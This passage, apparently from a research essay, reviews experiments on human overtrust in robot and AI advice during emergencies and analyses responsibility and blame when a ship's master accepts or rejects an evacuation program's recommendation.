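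The Georgia Tech volunteers had no crowd to follow, so the fairest comparison is with the on-screen trials without a crowd, where 60% followed a mistaken robot. If the true rate at Georgia Tech had also been 60%, the chance of all 13 people following the robot after it made a mistake would have been about 0.1%. The physical setting probably made a difference, perhaps because of the smoke, the robot's presence or the knowledge that researchers were nearby.

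However, people do not always follow physical robots. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* reviews a simulated evacuation by another group in which only about 12% of people followed a physical robot. Differences in the robot, the building and the people present may matter as much as whether the experiment is physical.

Virtual reality is a compromise between a computer game and a staged fire. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeats a physical evacuation in a matching virtual building. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were close to those in the original. This supports using virtual reality for that kind of test, but the match may not hold for other kinds. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* describes earlier research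 on smoke in a hotel, shown on a screen and staged in the real building. People made similar choices on screen and in the building in some scenarios but not in others.

Neither method can reproduce real danger. Wagner warns that fear can impair judgement, so people may not react to a real emergency as they do in a laboratory. It is also hard to guess how fear would change the results, because a frightened person might follow any clear instruction or might run for the door they know.

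Following a machine's advice can help people escape when the advice is sound. *Assistive Mobile Application for Fire Emergency Evacuation of Visually Impaired People* summarises a test of a smartphone voice guide in a university basement. All 26 participants got out with the guide, compared with 58% without it. Making every guide less convincing in response to the Georgia Tech result could therefore make evacuations more dangerous.

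Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, argue that legal liability and the difficulty of managing trust largely rule out robots as authoritative guides, so they tested how robots should get out of people's way instead. In a virtual hotel fire, 56 participants preferred robots that pulled over to the side of the corridor, or into a niche if there was one, and least liked those that took the shortest path to the exit. Robots that only move aside avoid the risk of leading people the wrong way, but they also can't help anyone find a way out.

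### When the machine advises staying

In nearly all these experiments, an alarm had already signaled people to leave, and the robot affected only their route. A master who rejects a program's evacuation advice makes a different decision, because staying aboard may be the safest choice.

Colin Holbrook's laboratory at the University of California, Merced builds virtual emergencies, including fires with heat, smoke and the smell of burning. UC Merced reports that in one of the laboratory's studies, more than half of the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

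That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have delayed anyway. The psychological model mentioned earlier predicts that about 75% of people do nothing at the start of a disaster. A robot that says "stay" may change some people's minds but only give others a reason for what they were already doing.

In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues designed a virtual shooting that includes the necessary comparison, a version in which people act without the robot's advice. In that version, the robot announces an emergency and switches itself off. In the others, it recommends hiding when there are exits nearby, then tries to lead the participant towards a distant exit near the gunman, although other people have just escaped through closer ones.

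The design also addresses the concern that participants follow the robot because they think the experiment requires it. Before the shooting, they explore a building freely, learn that they may use any exit, and lead the robot out by a door of their choice. They also see it make two navigation mistakes. Participants who still follow it are less likely to be doing so because they think they have to, though they all know that the gunman is not real. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, describe a similar test with a fire, in which smoke overcomes bystanders while the robot leads the participant past marked exits.

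In real emergencies, people have been wrongly told to stay. Wagner notes that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, public address announcements told people who were evacuating to return to their desks. As on the Sewol, the advice came from people, but an automated system could make the same mistake if nobody updated it as the danger grew.

### Disagreement about whether to kill

When the guide robots gave people a direction to follow, most had not yet committed to a different one. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to make a decision first and then had a robot contradict it.

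The participants took part in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on every image marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians and rate their confidence. A robot then gave its own answer, which disagreed with the participant's in half of the rounds, chosen at random. The participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile, without ever being told which answers were right.

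The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. When the robot introduced itself, it said that it could be wrong and that the decisions were up to the participant. The researchers ran the experiment in a university laboratory and then online with a larger and more varied group.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
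| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct in the end when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Since the advice was random, people would have done best to ignore it. In the laboratory, it reduced their accuracy by about 18 percentage points when the robot disagreed with them and had almost no effect when the robot agreed. The average loss over all rounds was about nine points.

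Changing an answer could have been rational, given what the participants believed. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own only 2.85. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is right 85% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, that person should think there is about a 69% chance that the robot is right. The participants misjudged the robot's accuracy and had no results they could use to correct their estimate. A master using an evacuation program in his first real emergency would be in much the same position.

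The amount of disagreement gave them only a weak clue that the advice was worthless. If the robot had been right 85% of the time, it would have disagreed with such a person in about four of the 12 rounds, and it disagreed in about six.

People who were less sure of their answer were more likely to change it when the robot disagreed. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66%, compared with 49% for those who changed it. Those who changed their answer were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have deferred to the robot without becoming convinced that it was right.

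Participants were selective in following the robot, though. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so what they had seen still partly informed their decisions. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that the consequences of a mistake influenced them.

The task was designed to make people unsure by showing them images too briefly to remember well. A sailor standing in a dry compartment has much better evidence against a program's flood warning and would probably be harder to persuade. The result applies more directly to a master who has to judge the ship's stability from a few uncertain reports.

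People may also resist a machine more when the disagreement is about values. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, compares advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants who received the robot's advice often doubted its moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some would use the robot for information but not for moral guidance. None described following its advice blindly, but these are their own accounts of their reasoning, and Holbrook's participants might also have denied following blindly.

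If this difference holds aboard ship, a master might accept a program's estimate of when the ship will capsize but reject its judgement that a helicopter crew should risk a rescue. That would be sensible, but he could do it only if the program displayed the estimate and the judgement separately.

### Pilots and other operators

Most volunteers in the experiments so far had no training for the emergency they faced. Experiments on operating a vehicle resemble a crew's work more closely, although they rarely involve evacuation.

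In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues), 28 non-pilots each identified ships from a simulated patrol aircraft while an automated pilot flew it. In one version, the automated pilot followed a fixed pattern and the participant had to steer the aircraft away from armed ships. In the other, the automated pilot avoided armed ships by itself, which greatly reduced the damage to the aircraft when there were many ships.

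Occasionally, the avoidance software could not find a safe path. It flew into range of the enemy's weapons without warning, and some participants failed to take over. This is an error of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automation doesn't warn them about it. Participants also knew less about their surroundings when the software did the steering. In the busy scenario, 70% correctly answered a question about the ships when they steered themselves, but only 44% did when the software avoided the ships for them. The questions were not identical, so some of this difference may be because one was harder.

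Participants who experienced a failure said they trusted the automated pilot less afterwards. A crew might likewise trust its system less after a bad forecast in a drill, but in a real flood the first bad forecast could kill them.

Professional pilots took part in a small study of an "intelligent assistant" by Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*. The assistant worked through the checklist for an overheating engine after one pilot had become incapacitated. It displayed each action with a 5-to-10-second countdown, during which the remaining pilot could stop it. This arrangement corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

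The four pilots wanted the assistant to handle checklist actions and leave the larger decisions to them. They thought switching off an engine was too significant for the assistant to do alone, even though it was on the checklist. They also disliked its spoken commentary, because it could mask other sounds they needed to hear. A related problem occurred on Qantas Flight 32, when the pilots mistook a cabin call for a system warning.

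Four pilots are too few to show how the profession would respond, and their opinions do not show whether they would accept bad advice under pressure. Researchers are also beginning to study emergency responders, and Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI* (2026) describes a study of how people train and perform when paired with a robot in an emergency. To learn how mariners would behave, researchers would need to test experienced crews with a program that sometimes recommends abandoning a ship that will stay afloat or staying on one that will sink.

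### Mistakes and false alarms

A crew who have heard too many false alarms may fail to respond to a real one. According to Georgia Tech's account of the robot experiment, people often stay in a building when a fire alarm sounds. Wagner said that after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. Neither observation proves that false alarms were the cause, since people may also stay because they are confused, busy or unable to use the stairs.

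In laboratory tests with unreliable alarms, many people respond at roughly the rate at which the alarms are real. If a quarter of the alarms are real, they respond to about a quarter of all alarms. This is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell real alarms from false ones, because they will ignore about three quarters of the real dangers.

On the workboat, about 16% of the better gas alarm's warnings were real, and each person's risk of death was 5% if they left at once and 8.1% if they stayed. A crew who left on 16% of such alarms and stayed on the rest would face an average risk of about 7.6%. Leaving every time would reduce that to 5%, even though five out of six evacuations would be unnecessary. Checking first would be better still.

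The robot experiments tested bad directions rather than false alarms, and a single error was enough to change people's behaviour. A false alarm might damage trust less if the crew understood its cause. For example, if an engineer replaced a faulty detector, the crew could reasonably keep trusting the others. If nobody explained the error, they might stop trusting all the detectors.

In simulated evacuations, a robot's apology or promise to do better helped to restore trust if it came when people next had to decide whether to trust the robot, but not if it came straight after the mistake. Restoring trust is useful only if the robot has improved, because people who are persuaded to follow a robot that gets lost again have made a worse decision.

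### Better decisions or more compliance

Experimenters often measure how many people follow a machine. That is a good measure of success only if the machine is right. Suppose a crew and a program disagree ten times, and compare three ways in which the crew might respond:

| How the crew respond | Correct decisions if the program is right 7 times | Correct decisions if the program is right 3 times |
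|---|---|---|
| Follow 90% of its advice, right or wrong | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Follow all of its advice | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Follow 80% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice | 7.7 | 7.3 |

The third crew follow the program less than the others but make the best decisions in both cases. A good way of presenting advice would help other crews tell right advice from wrong, and so decide more like the third crew.

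In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) used the same simulated office, with the robot that had made a mistake and the crowd running the other way. With no message, 12% of people followed the robot. A simple request to follow raised this to 22%, and adding "because I am a robot" raised it to 25%, but neither increase was statistically significant. When the robot called itself an emergency robot, 32% followed, and when it said it knew the closest exit, 44% did. Both of these increases over no message were statistically significant.

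The most effective reason was also misleading, because both exits were equally far away, and people could not check it in the time they had. The experiment therefore shows that a relevant reason can increase compliance, but gives no evidence that it improves decisions. To test that, the researchers would have to make the robot's exit better in some tests and worse in others, and see whether the reasons helped people tell the difference.

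In a second test, the robot gave a longer explanation that described the emergency, its knowledge of the building and how it used its camera to find an unblocked exit. About 39% of people followed it, not meaningfully different from the 42% who followed it after the short message. The longer message added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

Asking the crew for their own assessment before showing them the program's advice should at least record their independent judgement, but it does not prevent overtrust. Holbrook's participants all gave their own answer first, and most still changed it when a random adviser disagreed. The method may reduce overtrust compared with showing the advice immediately, but Holbrook's experiment did not test this.

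Making people think harder may work better. Holbrook and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and others on planning healthy meals, in which methods that forced people to reason analytically reduced overtrust in an AI. They suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Both would need testing in emergencies, because the delay could use up the time available to escape. Showing advice only on request is also risky because a crew who do not suspect flooding will not ask about it.

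**Admitting uncertainty.** Robinette told R&D World that robots "need to be able to tell people when they should not be trusted." A general warning is probably not enough, because Holbrook's robot admitted that it was fallible and most people still deferred to it. A specific confidence figure might work better. In that experiment, an accurate display would have shown a 50% chance that the robot was right in every round, so participants could have seen that its advice was worthless. But a confidence figure helps only if it is well calibrated, and an overconfident program's figure could make a bad recommendation more convincing.

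**Answering a refusal.** Holbrook's online experiment also compared a robot that only displayed its answer with two that talked and responded to the participant's choices, sometimes by saying they disagreed. The talking robots changed slightly more minds, 68% to 69% compared with 65%. They gave no extra evidence, so any added influence didn't help people judge whether the robot was right. People who rejected the talking humanoid robot's advice lost about 11 percentage points of confidence, compared with 7 for the silent robot.

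When a crew rejects the system's advice, the system's reply is more useful if it includes something the crew can check. For example, "the water in compartment four has risen 20 centimetres since you decided to stay" gives the master a reason to send someone to look. The experiments so far have mostly tested replies like "I disagree", which only put pressure on him.

### When a recommendation becomes an override in effect

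An advisory system cannot override its crew, but if the crew would accept whatever it recommended, its recommendation would in effect be the decision.

Whether a recommendation amounts to an override depends on whether the crew could have recognised bad advice and refused it. Persuasion alone does not make it one. When the chief engineer of the Costa Concordia urged the master to abandon ship, he had seen the flooding and was right. If he had persuaded the master sooner, the master would still have made the decision himself, and it would have been a better one.

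Researchers can test whether a crew can tell good advice from bad by giving it both and comparing how often it follows each. Holbrook's participants would get a mixed result, because they changed their answers more readily when they had been wrong but still followed a random adviser in most disagreements. The 13 Georgia Tech volunteers who saw the robot get lost followed it just as often as the 13 who did not.

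A program can gain influence by repeating its advice, even if the advice doesn't improve. Suppose a master has a 30% chance of giving in each time a program advises him to leave, and each attempt is independent. The chance that he is still refusing falls from 70% after one attempt to about 17% after five. A program that could hold a conversation might offer a new argument each time, and a tired master might eventually accept one just to end the discussion.

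If the water has risen between the first recommendation and the fifth, the master has a good reason to change his mind, and the program should be able to tell him that it has. An experiment can test whether crews are responding to new evidence or to repetition by repeating the advice while the readings stay the same. If crews give way about as often as they do when the readings get worse, they are responding to the repetition rather than to the flooding.

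## Who is responsible, and who gets blamed

A crew who accept whatever a program recommends still have the right to refuse, so others may hold them responsible if the advice is wrong. Suppose a program on a flooding cargo ship recommends abandoning ship at night. The master agrees, two sailors drown while boarding a raft, and another vessel finds the ship afloat at dawn. "Who was responsible?" can then have four different answers.

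The master had the duty to decide because the law gives him authority over the order to abandon ship. Whether he is morally responsible for the deaths depends on what he knew and whether he had a real choice. Courts decide legal liability and may send someone to prison or make a company pay damages. Public blame comes from newspapers, colleagues and the sailors' families, often before any investigation is complete.

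*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and adds conditions for each kind of responsibility. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others generally expect. The master helped cause the two deaths, but he deserves blame only if he could have discovered that the ship would probably stay afloat.

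Liability follows different rules. In a negligence claim, the families would have to show that someone owed the sailors a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the deaths. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. The program cannot be liable, because no legal system treats it as a person. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be morally responsible either, because it cannot choose to act differently.

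### How responsibility is spread

Porter and colleagues analyze a hypothetical collision. A remote operator is about to steer a crewless ship away from another vessel when the radio link fails. The ship's own collision-avoidance system takes over, but salt covers its cameras and it cannot identify the vessel in time. Several of the other vessel's crew die.

The operator is not morally responsible for failing to steer, because the link was down, but may be responsible for not warning the other vessel. The owner should have kept the cameras clean, and the manufacturer decided that the system was safe to install. The victims' lawyers might base their claim on the cameras because a fault there is easier to prove than one in the software, so the party that pays may not be the one most at fault.

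The same method works for an evacuation:

| Who | What they control | What they might have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Whether and when to leave | Ignoring clear evidence, or failing to muster people in time |
| Crew | Reports, pumps and boats | Not reporting what they found |
| Operator or expert ashore | Outside advice and rescue | Giving confident advice without knowing conditions aboard |
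| Company | Maintenance, training and working conditions | Leaving a faulty sensor in place, or punishing masters who refuse advice |
| Makers of the system | Its accuracy, display and instructions | Concealing a high false-alarm rate |

Several parties can be responsible for the same accident, and one party's fault does not cancel another's. After the Costa Concordia accident, an Italian court sentenced the captain to 16 years in prison. Five other people, including the company's crisis coordinator, received shorter sentences through plea bargains, and the company paid a €1 million fine.

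### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think a machine can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. He imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay. If the vehicle fell into a hole, nobody would hold the technician responsible, and society would bear the loss.

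Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns from the ground it has crossed. If it falls into a hole, no operator command caused the fall, and the programmer can reply that the program was sound and the mistake came from what the vehicle learned on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine's action to be held responsible for it.

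Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. If such a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, the possible culprits are its designers, the officer who ordered its use and the weapon itself. Sparrow argues that none of them could fairly be held responsible for it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

An advisory system may still leave a responsibility gap even though a person always makes the decision, because that person may be unable to judge the advice. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He notes that having an expert check each diagnosis would solve the problem of responsibility, but the program exists because there is no expert. The senior survivor in a sunken submarine would be in the same position when using SEAREX.

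Critics reply that someone chose to put the machine there. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what a weapon does. On Himmelreich's account, a commander is responsible because he controls whether the weapon is deployed, provided that he had a real choice and could have avoided the risk by not deploying it. A shipping company that installs an evacuation program usually has such a choice, but a master who finds the program already on his bridge does not.

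*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone accept responsibility in advance in exchange for the prestige of a high office. A ship's master already does something like this. This ensures that somebody answers for the outcome, but it doesn't show that the master deserves blame for a fault he could not have found. It might also reduce the pressure on the company to fix the fault. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling large technology companies.

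The drowned sailors' families could receive compensation even if nobody was at fault. Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of such accidents.

### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design systems so that the gap never appears. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gives two conditions a system must meet to be under such control.

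The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts around it and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. If the people who installed an evacuation program care about the danger to a helicopter crew and the program ignores that danger, it fails this condition even if the master can switch it off.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Signing a form is not enough if the signer had no control over the outcome. A master who has never learned how often the program gives false alarms would be a poor candidate, but the engineer who measured the rate and approved the program might qualify.

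Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds the idea of meaningful human control ambiguous. For instance, it is unclear whether a system should follow the reasons people actually have or the reasons they ought to have. If a company wants to save its cargo and its crew want to live, a program that followed the company's reasons could keep the crew aboard too long.

The tracing condition is also weak in practice because a company could claim to meet it by naming the master, regardless of how much he understood about the program.

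### Blaming the nearest person

Even when responsibility is unclear, people usually find someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame often falls on the human operator nearest the accident, who had only limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

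One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters. An Associated Press story opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the poor control-room design only at the end.

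In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down. Porter and colleagues agree that the driver was negligent but note that she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

Elish does not think operators are wrongly blamed after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators could not see the fault, and investigators had identified it before the story became widely known. Elish therefore expects misplaced blame mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which the operator knew that something was wrong. A shipwreck fits that description well.

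Her argument concerns how the American public and press see accidents, and it does not imply that every operator is innocent. The Costa Concordia's master had poor equipment but still knew enough to muster his passengers, so most of the blame for the delay was fair. It would have been much less fair if he had received no reports from below and a faulty program had indicated that the ship was safe.

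### Four outcomes

A crew can follow or reject a program's advice, and the advice can turn out right or wrong. Take a program that recommends leaving a flooding ship:

| | The ship sinks, so the advice was right | The ship floats, so the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The crew leave | Most people survive, though some may die in the boats | People may die in an unnecessary evacuation |
| The crew stay | People die aboard | Everyone is safe |

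When the crew follow correct advice, the master has made a good decision, and the program's makers deserve some of the credit. If a lifeboat then fails and people drown, the decision to leave was still a good one, and responsibility for the deaths lies with whoever should have maintained the lifeboat.

**The crew follow wrong advice.** The master shares responsibility if he had good evidence against the program, such as a report that the supposedly flooded compartment was dry. If the advice was wrong because of a sensor fault the company had known about for months, the company is mainly responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If the workboat's crew left because they could not check the better gas alarm, they would usually find there had been no leak, but neither they nor the alarm's makers would have done anything wrong.

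If the crew stay after the system correctly advises them to leave, the master is mainly responsible, provided he understood the warning, had time to act and had no good reason to stay. The company shares the responsibility if the system had given six false alarms that month and nobody had repaired it. The makers also share it if the screen showed only the word "leave" and the master could not find out why.

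When the crew reject wrong advice, the master deserves credit if he had a reason to doubt it, but if he ignores every warning, he was just lucky. There may be no investigation because nobody was hurt, but the company and the makers should still find out why the program was wrong, since the next crew might obey it.

If two masters reject the same advice on the same evidence and only one ship sinks, only that ship's master is likely to face a court.

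These judgements assume that the master had a fair chance to decide. *Bad, mad, and cooked*, an analysis of military teams that use AI, describes how operators can lack one: *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) mentions decisions made too quickly, wrong information, and systems that people had learned to trust with little supervision. For an evacuation, the requirements would be roughly these:

- Time. If a ship will capsize in 12 minutes and the boats take 10, the master has two minutes to read the warning, question it and decide. He could fairly answer for ignoring it, but not for failing to find a hidden sensor fault.
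- Information. He needs the program's readings, its estimate and its false-alarm rate, as well as the crew's own reports.
- Training. He should have practised with advice that was sometimes wrong, in both directions, so that he knows what a bad recommendation looks like.

If one of these is missing, more of the responsibility falls on whoever could have provided it. A confusing display is the makers' fault, and poor training is the company's. If the hull failed suddenly, the shortage of time may be nobody's fault.

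### What people say in surveys

The public does not always apply such distinctions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. When both did, they blamed the human more:

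| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Written stories, other types of car | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between killing one person and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Imitation news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Imitation news articles, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Studies consistently find that people blame humans more than machines for mistakes they share, but the effect was very small in the largest and most representative study. This research therefore doesn't show that the public overwhelmingly blames the humans.

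In the same data, people blamed drivers somewhat more for wrongly overriding the machine than for failing to correct its mistake. This comparison is closer to the case of rejecting advice. In the first study's statistical model, wrongly overriding the machine received about 85 points of blame and failing to correct it about 76. In the second study, the figures were about 82 and 68. In the stories, though, wrongly intervening meant swerving into someone, which may seem worse than doing nothing, whereas a master who rejects advice to leave usually does nothing.

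Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame drivers less when they could not react. Their 250 participants read about a car that suddenly asked its driver to take over and then crashed. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and about 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but did not blame the driver less for it. Whether the driver had been reading the news or letting their mind wander made no significant difference.

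Working with a machine may itself attract blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's partner was an AI rather than another person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one (scores of about 35 and 37.5), and only when the decision-maker had followed the advice. That difference is too small to matter much.

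Other studies found more blame for the machine or its makers. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people judged an AI better able to foresee a harm than its user, by 68 points to 38, possibly because the AI acted last, directly before the harm. With an advisory system the crew act last, so the same tendency could lead people to blame them. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) often faulted users for not understanding an AI's limits or not switching it off, though some blamed its programmers.

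### Doctors who accept or reject advice

The closest match to an advisory system is in medicine, where the machine recommends and the doctor decides. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a doctor choosing a dose of chemotherapy. An AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

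Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans:

| Advice and decision | US, 2021 paper | US, 2026 paper | Germany, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
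| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

In each story, the doctor either followed advice that was wrong for the patient or rejected advice that was right. For the standard dose, Americans in the earlier experiment rated rejecting right advice 1.9 points less reasonable than following wrong advice, a large effect (1.14 standard deviations). In the repeat, the gap was only 0.7 points (about 0.4 standard deviations). It was also 0.7 points among a further 248 German doctors, whose profession supplies the experts that German courts rely on.

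For the unusual dose, accepting the advice had a small advantage in the earlier experiment (0.31 standard deviations), but in the repeat, accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent in every group. People therefore seem to punish a refusal mainly when the machine's advice matches normal practice. At sea, this might apply to a master who refused to muster passengers when both a program and the ship's own emergency plan called for it. He might have more freedom to reject a program's advice to leave a yacht that was still floating, because sailors normally advise staying aboard.

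### A right to refuse that is risky to use

If people punish wrong refusal more than wrong obedience, a master has a personal reason to obey even when he doubts the advice. Suppose he thinks the program has a 40% chance of being right. If both mistakes would be equally harmful, he should reject the advice. But if he expects a penalty of 1 for following wrong advice and 3 for rejecting right advice, obeying is safer for his career, because his expected penalty is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if he obeys and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if he refuses.

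If *F* is the penalty for following wrong advice and *R* is the penalty for rejecting right advice, refusing is safer for him only when the probability that the program is right is below *F* / (*F* + *R*). This threshold is 50% when the penalties are equal. If *F* is 1 and *R* is 3, it is 25%, so he would have to be more than 75% sure that the program was wrong. He would have the same legal authority but use it less often than he should.

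The surveys do not measure these penalties, and a decision rated unreasonable may not lead to one, but professionals do worry about them. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* feared legal trouble if their judgement differed from an AI's. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that if using AI becomes standard care, doctors may be liable for ignoring it and feel pressure to defer to it. Awad and colleagues suggest that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's mistake, so that the machine gets the blame.

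Records can add to the pressure. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently store an AI's findings with the patient's images. A ship's log could similarly keep the system's recommendation to leave without recording the sound of the pumps or the look of the water that persuaded the master to stay.

Pressure to obey is useful if the program is nearly always right and the crew are likely to refuse for bad reasons. Tobia and colleagues see their result partly as good news, because fear of lawsuits may not stop doctors from using helpful tools. But the pressure is dangerous because it is just as strong when the crew have found good evidence that the program is wrong.

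Porter and colleagues cite a proposal that, until product liability law changes, hospitals should use only AI tools that present information without recommending a treatment. This would spare doctors from having to defy a recommendation. But on a ship, the same restriction would leave the master to interpret the flooding alone, and he could still be blamed if he misread the display.

### How far cars and medicine resemble evacuation

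A driver in a partly automated car may have a second or two to take over from a machine that is already steering. This is more like an automatic evacuation that the master can veto than a recommendation. Cases involving cars are therefore better evidence about how people would blame a master who failed to stop a machine than about how they would blame one who declined its advice.

Doctors have the same role as a ship's master with an adviser, but they usually have more time and can compare the advice with a recognised standard of treatment. Few such standards exist for leaving a damaged ship. Tacconelli and colleagues also caution that people might judge decisions made under time pressure differently.

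Masters also face a personal risk that doctors do not, because a master who follows bad advice may drown with his crew. His wish to survive could outweigh any fear of a court, which would give him less incentive to obey than a doctor has. An expert ashore might have a stronger incentive than the master, since he is in no danger and has a career to protect.

The public may also be more forgiving of someone who shared the danger, or much less forgiving if he survived and his passengers did not. None of these experiments describes an evacuation, so they cannot show which reaction is more likely. Researchers could test this more directly by giving people the evidence a master had, varying whether he followed the program and whether the ship sank, and asking them to judge him, the company and the program's makers separately.

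## Design rules for a system that advises but cannot overrule

It is fair to hold a master responsible for rejecting a program's advice only if he had the time and information to judge it, which depends partly on how engineers design the program. The closest published guidance comes from aviation. In 2024 the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, set objectives for AI systems that work alongside pilots and air traffic controllers, including what a system should do when its solution differs from the human's. The guidance gives designers aims but reports no experiments, so a rule based on it alone is still expert judgement. Some rules for an evacuation adviser have better support from accidents, calculations or tests.

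### Before the voyage

Everyone aboard should know who makes the final decision on whether to leave, and who takes over if that person is disabled or out of reach. The system should store the same order of command and direct its recommendation to whoever is in charge at the time. Accidents support this rule. At Heathrow in 2016, for example, the cabin crew could not reach the commander.

The crew should also help set the probability at which the system recommends leaving. NASA's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018) describes a ground station for staff who help aircraft divert to other airports. Its users choose thresholds in advance for factors such as risk, delay and fuel. The thresholds determine whether the software acts and informs them, acts unless they veto it, offers them options or leaves the task to them. NASA calls this a working agreement. A ship's agreement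 could let the system switch on emergency lighting by itself but only give advice about leaving.

The workboat would need a separate threshold for each sea state, from 1% in a calm sea to 40% in a storm. The crew would also decide how much weight to give the danger to rescuers. NASA's participants rated adjustable weights 8.33 out of 9 for usefulness, but this rating measures their opinion, not the quality of their decisions.

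A threshold that the crew chose in harbour may not suit conditions at sea, so the master should be able to change it during an emergency. The display should keep showing what the system would recommend under the original setting, in case the master raises the threshold just to silence a warning.

Drills should let the crew practise disagreeing with the system. In some drills, the system would wrongly recommend abandoning a ship that will stay afloat or staying on one that will sink. Afterwards, an instructor would explain what evidence could have exposed the mistake. For ships with a remote operations centre, the IMO recommends emergency drills that involve the crew and the operators ashore, so the shore expert could practise disagreeing too.

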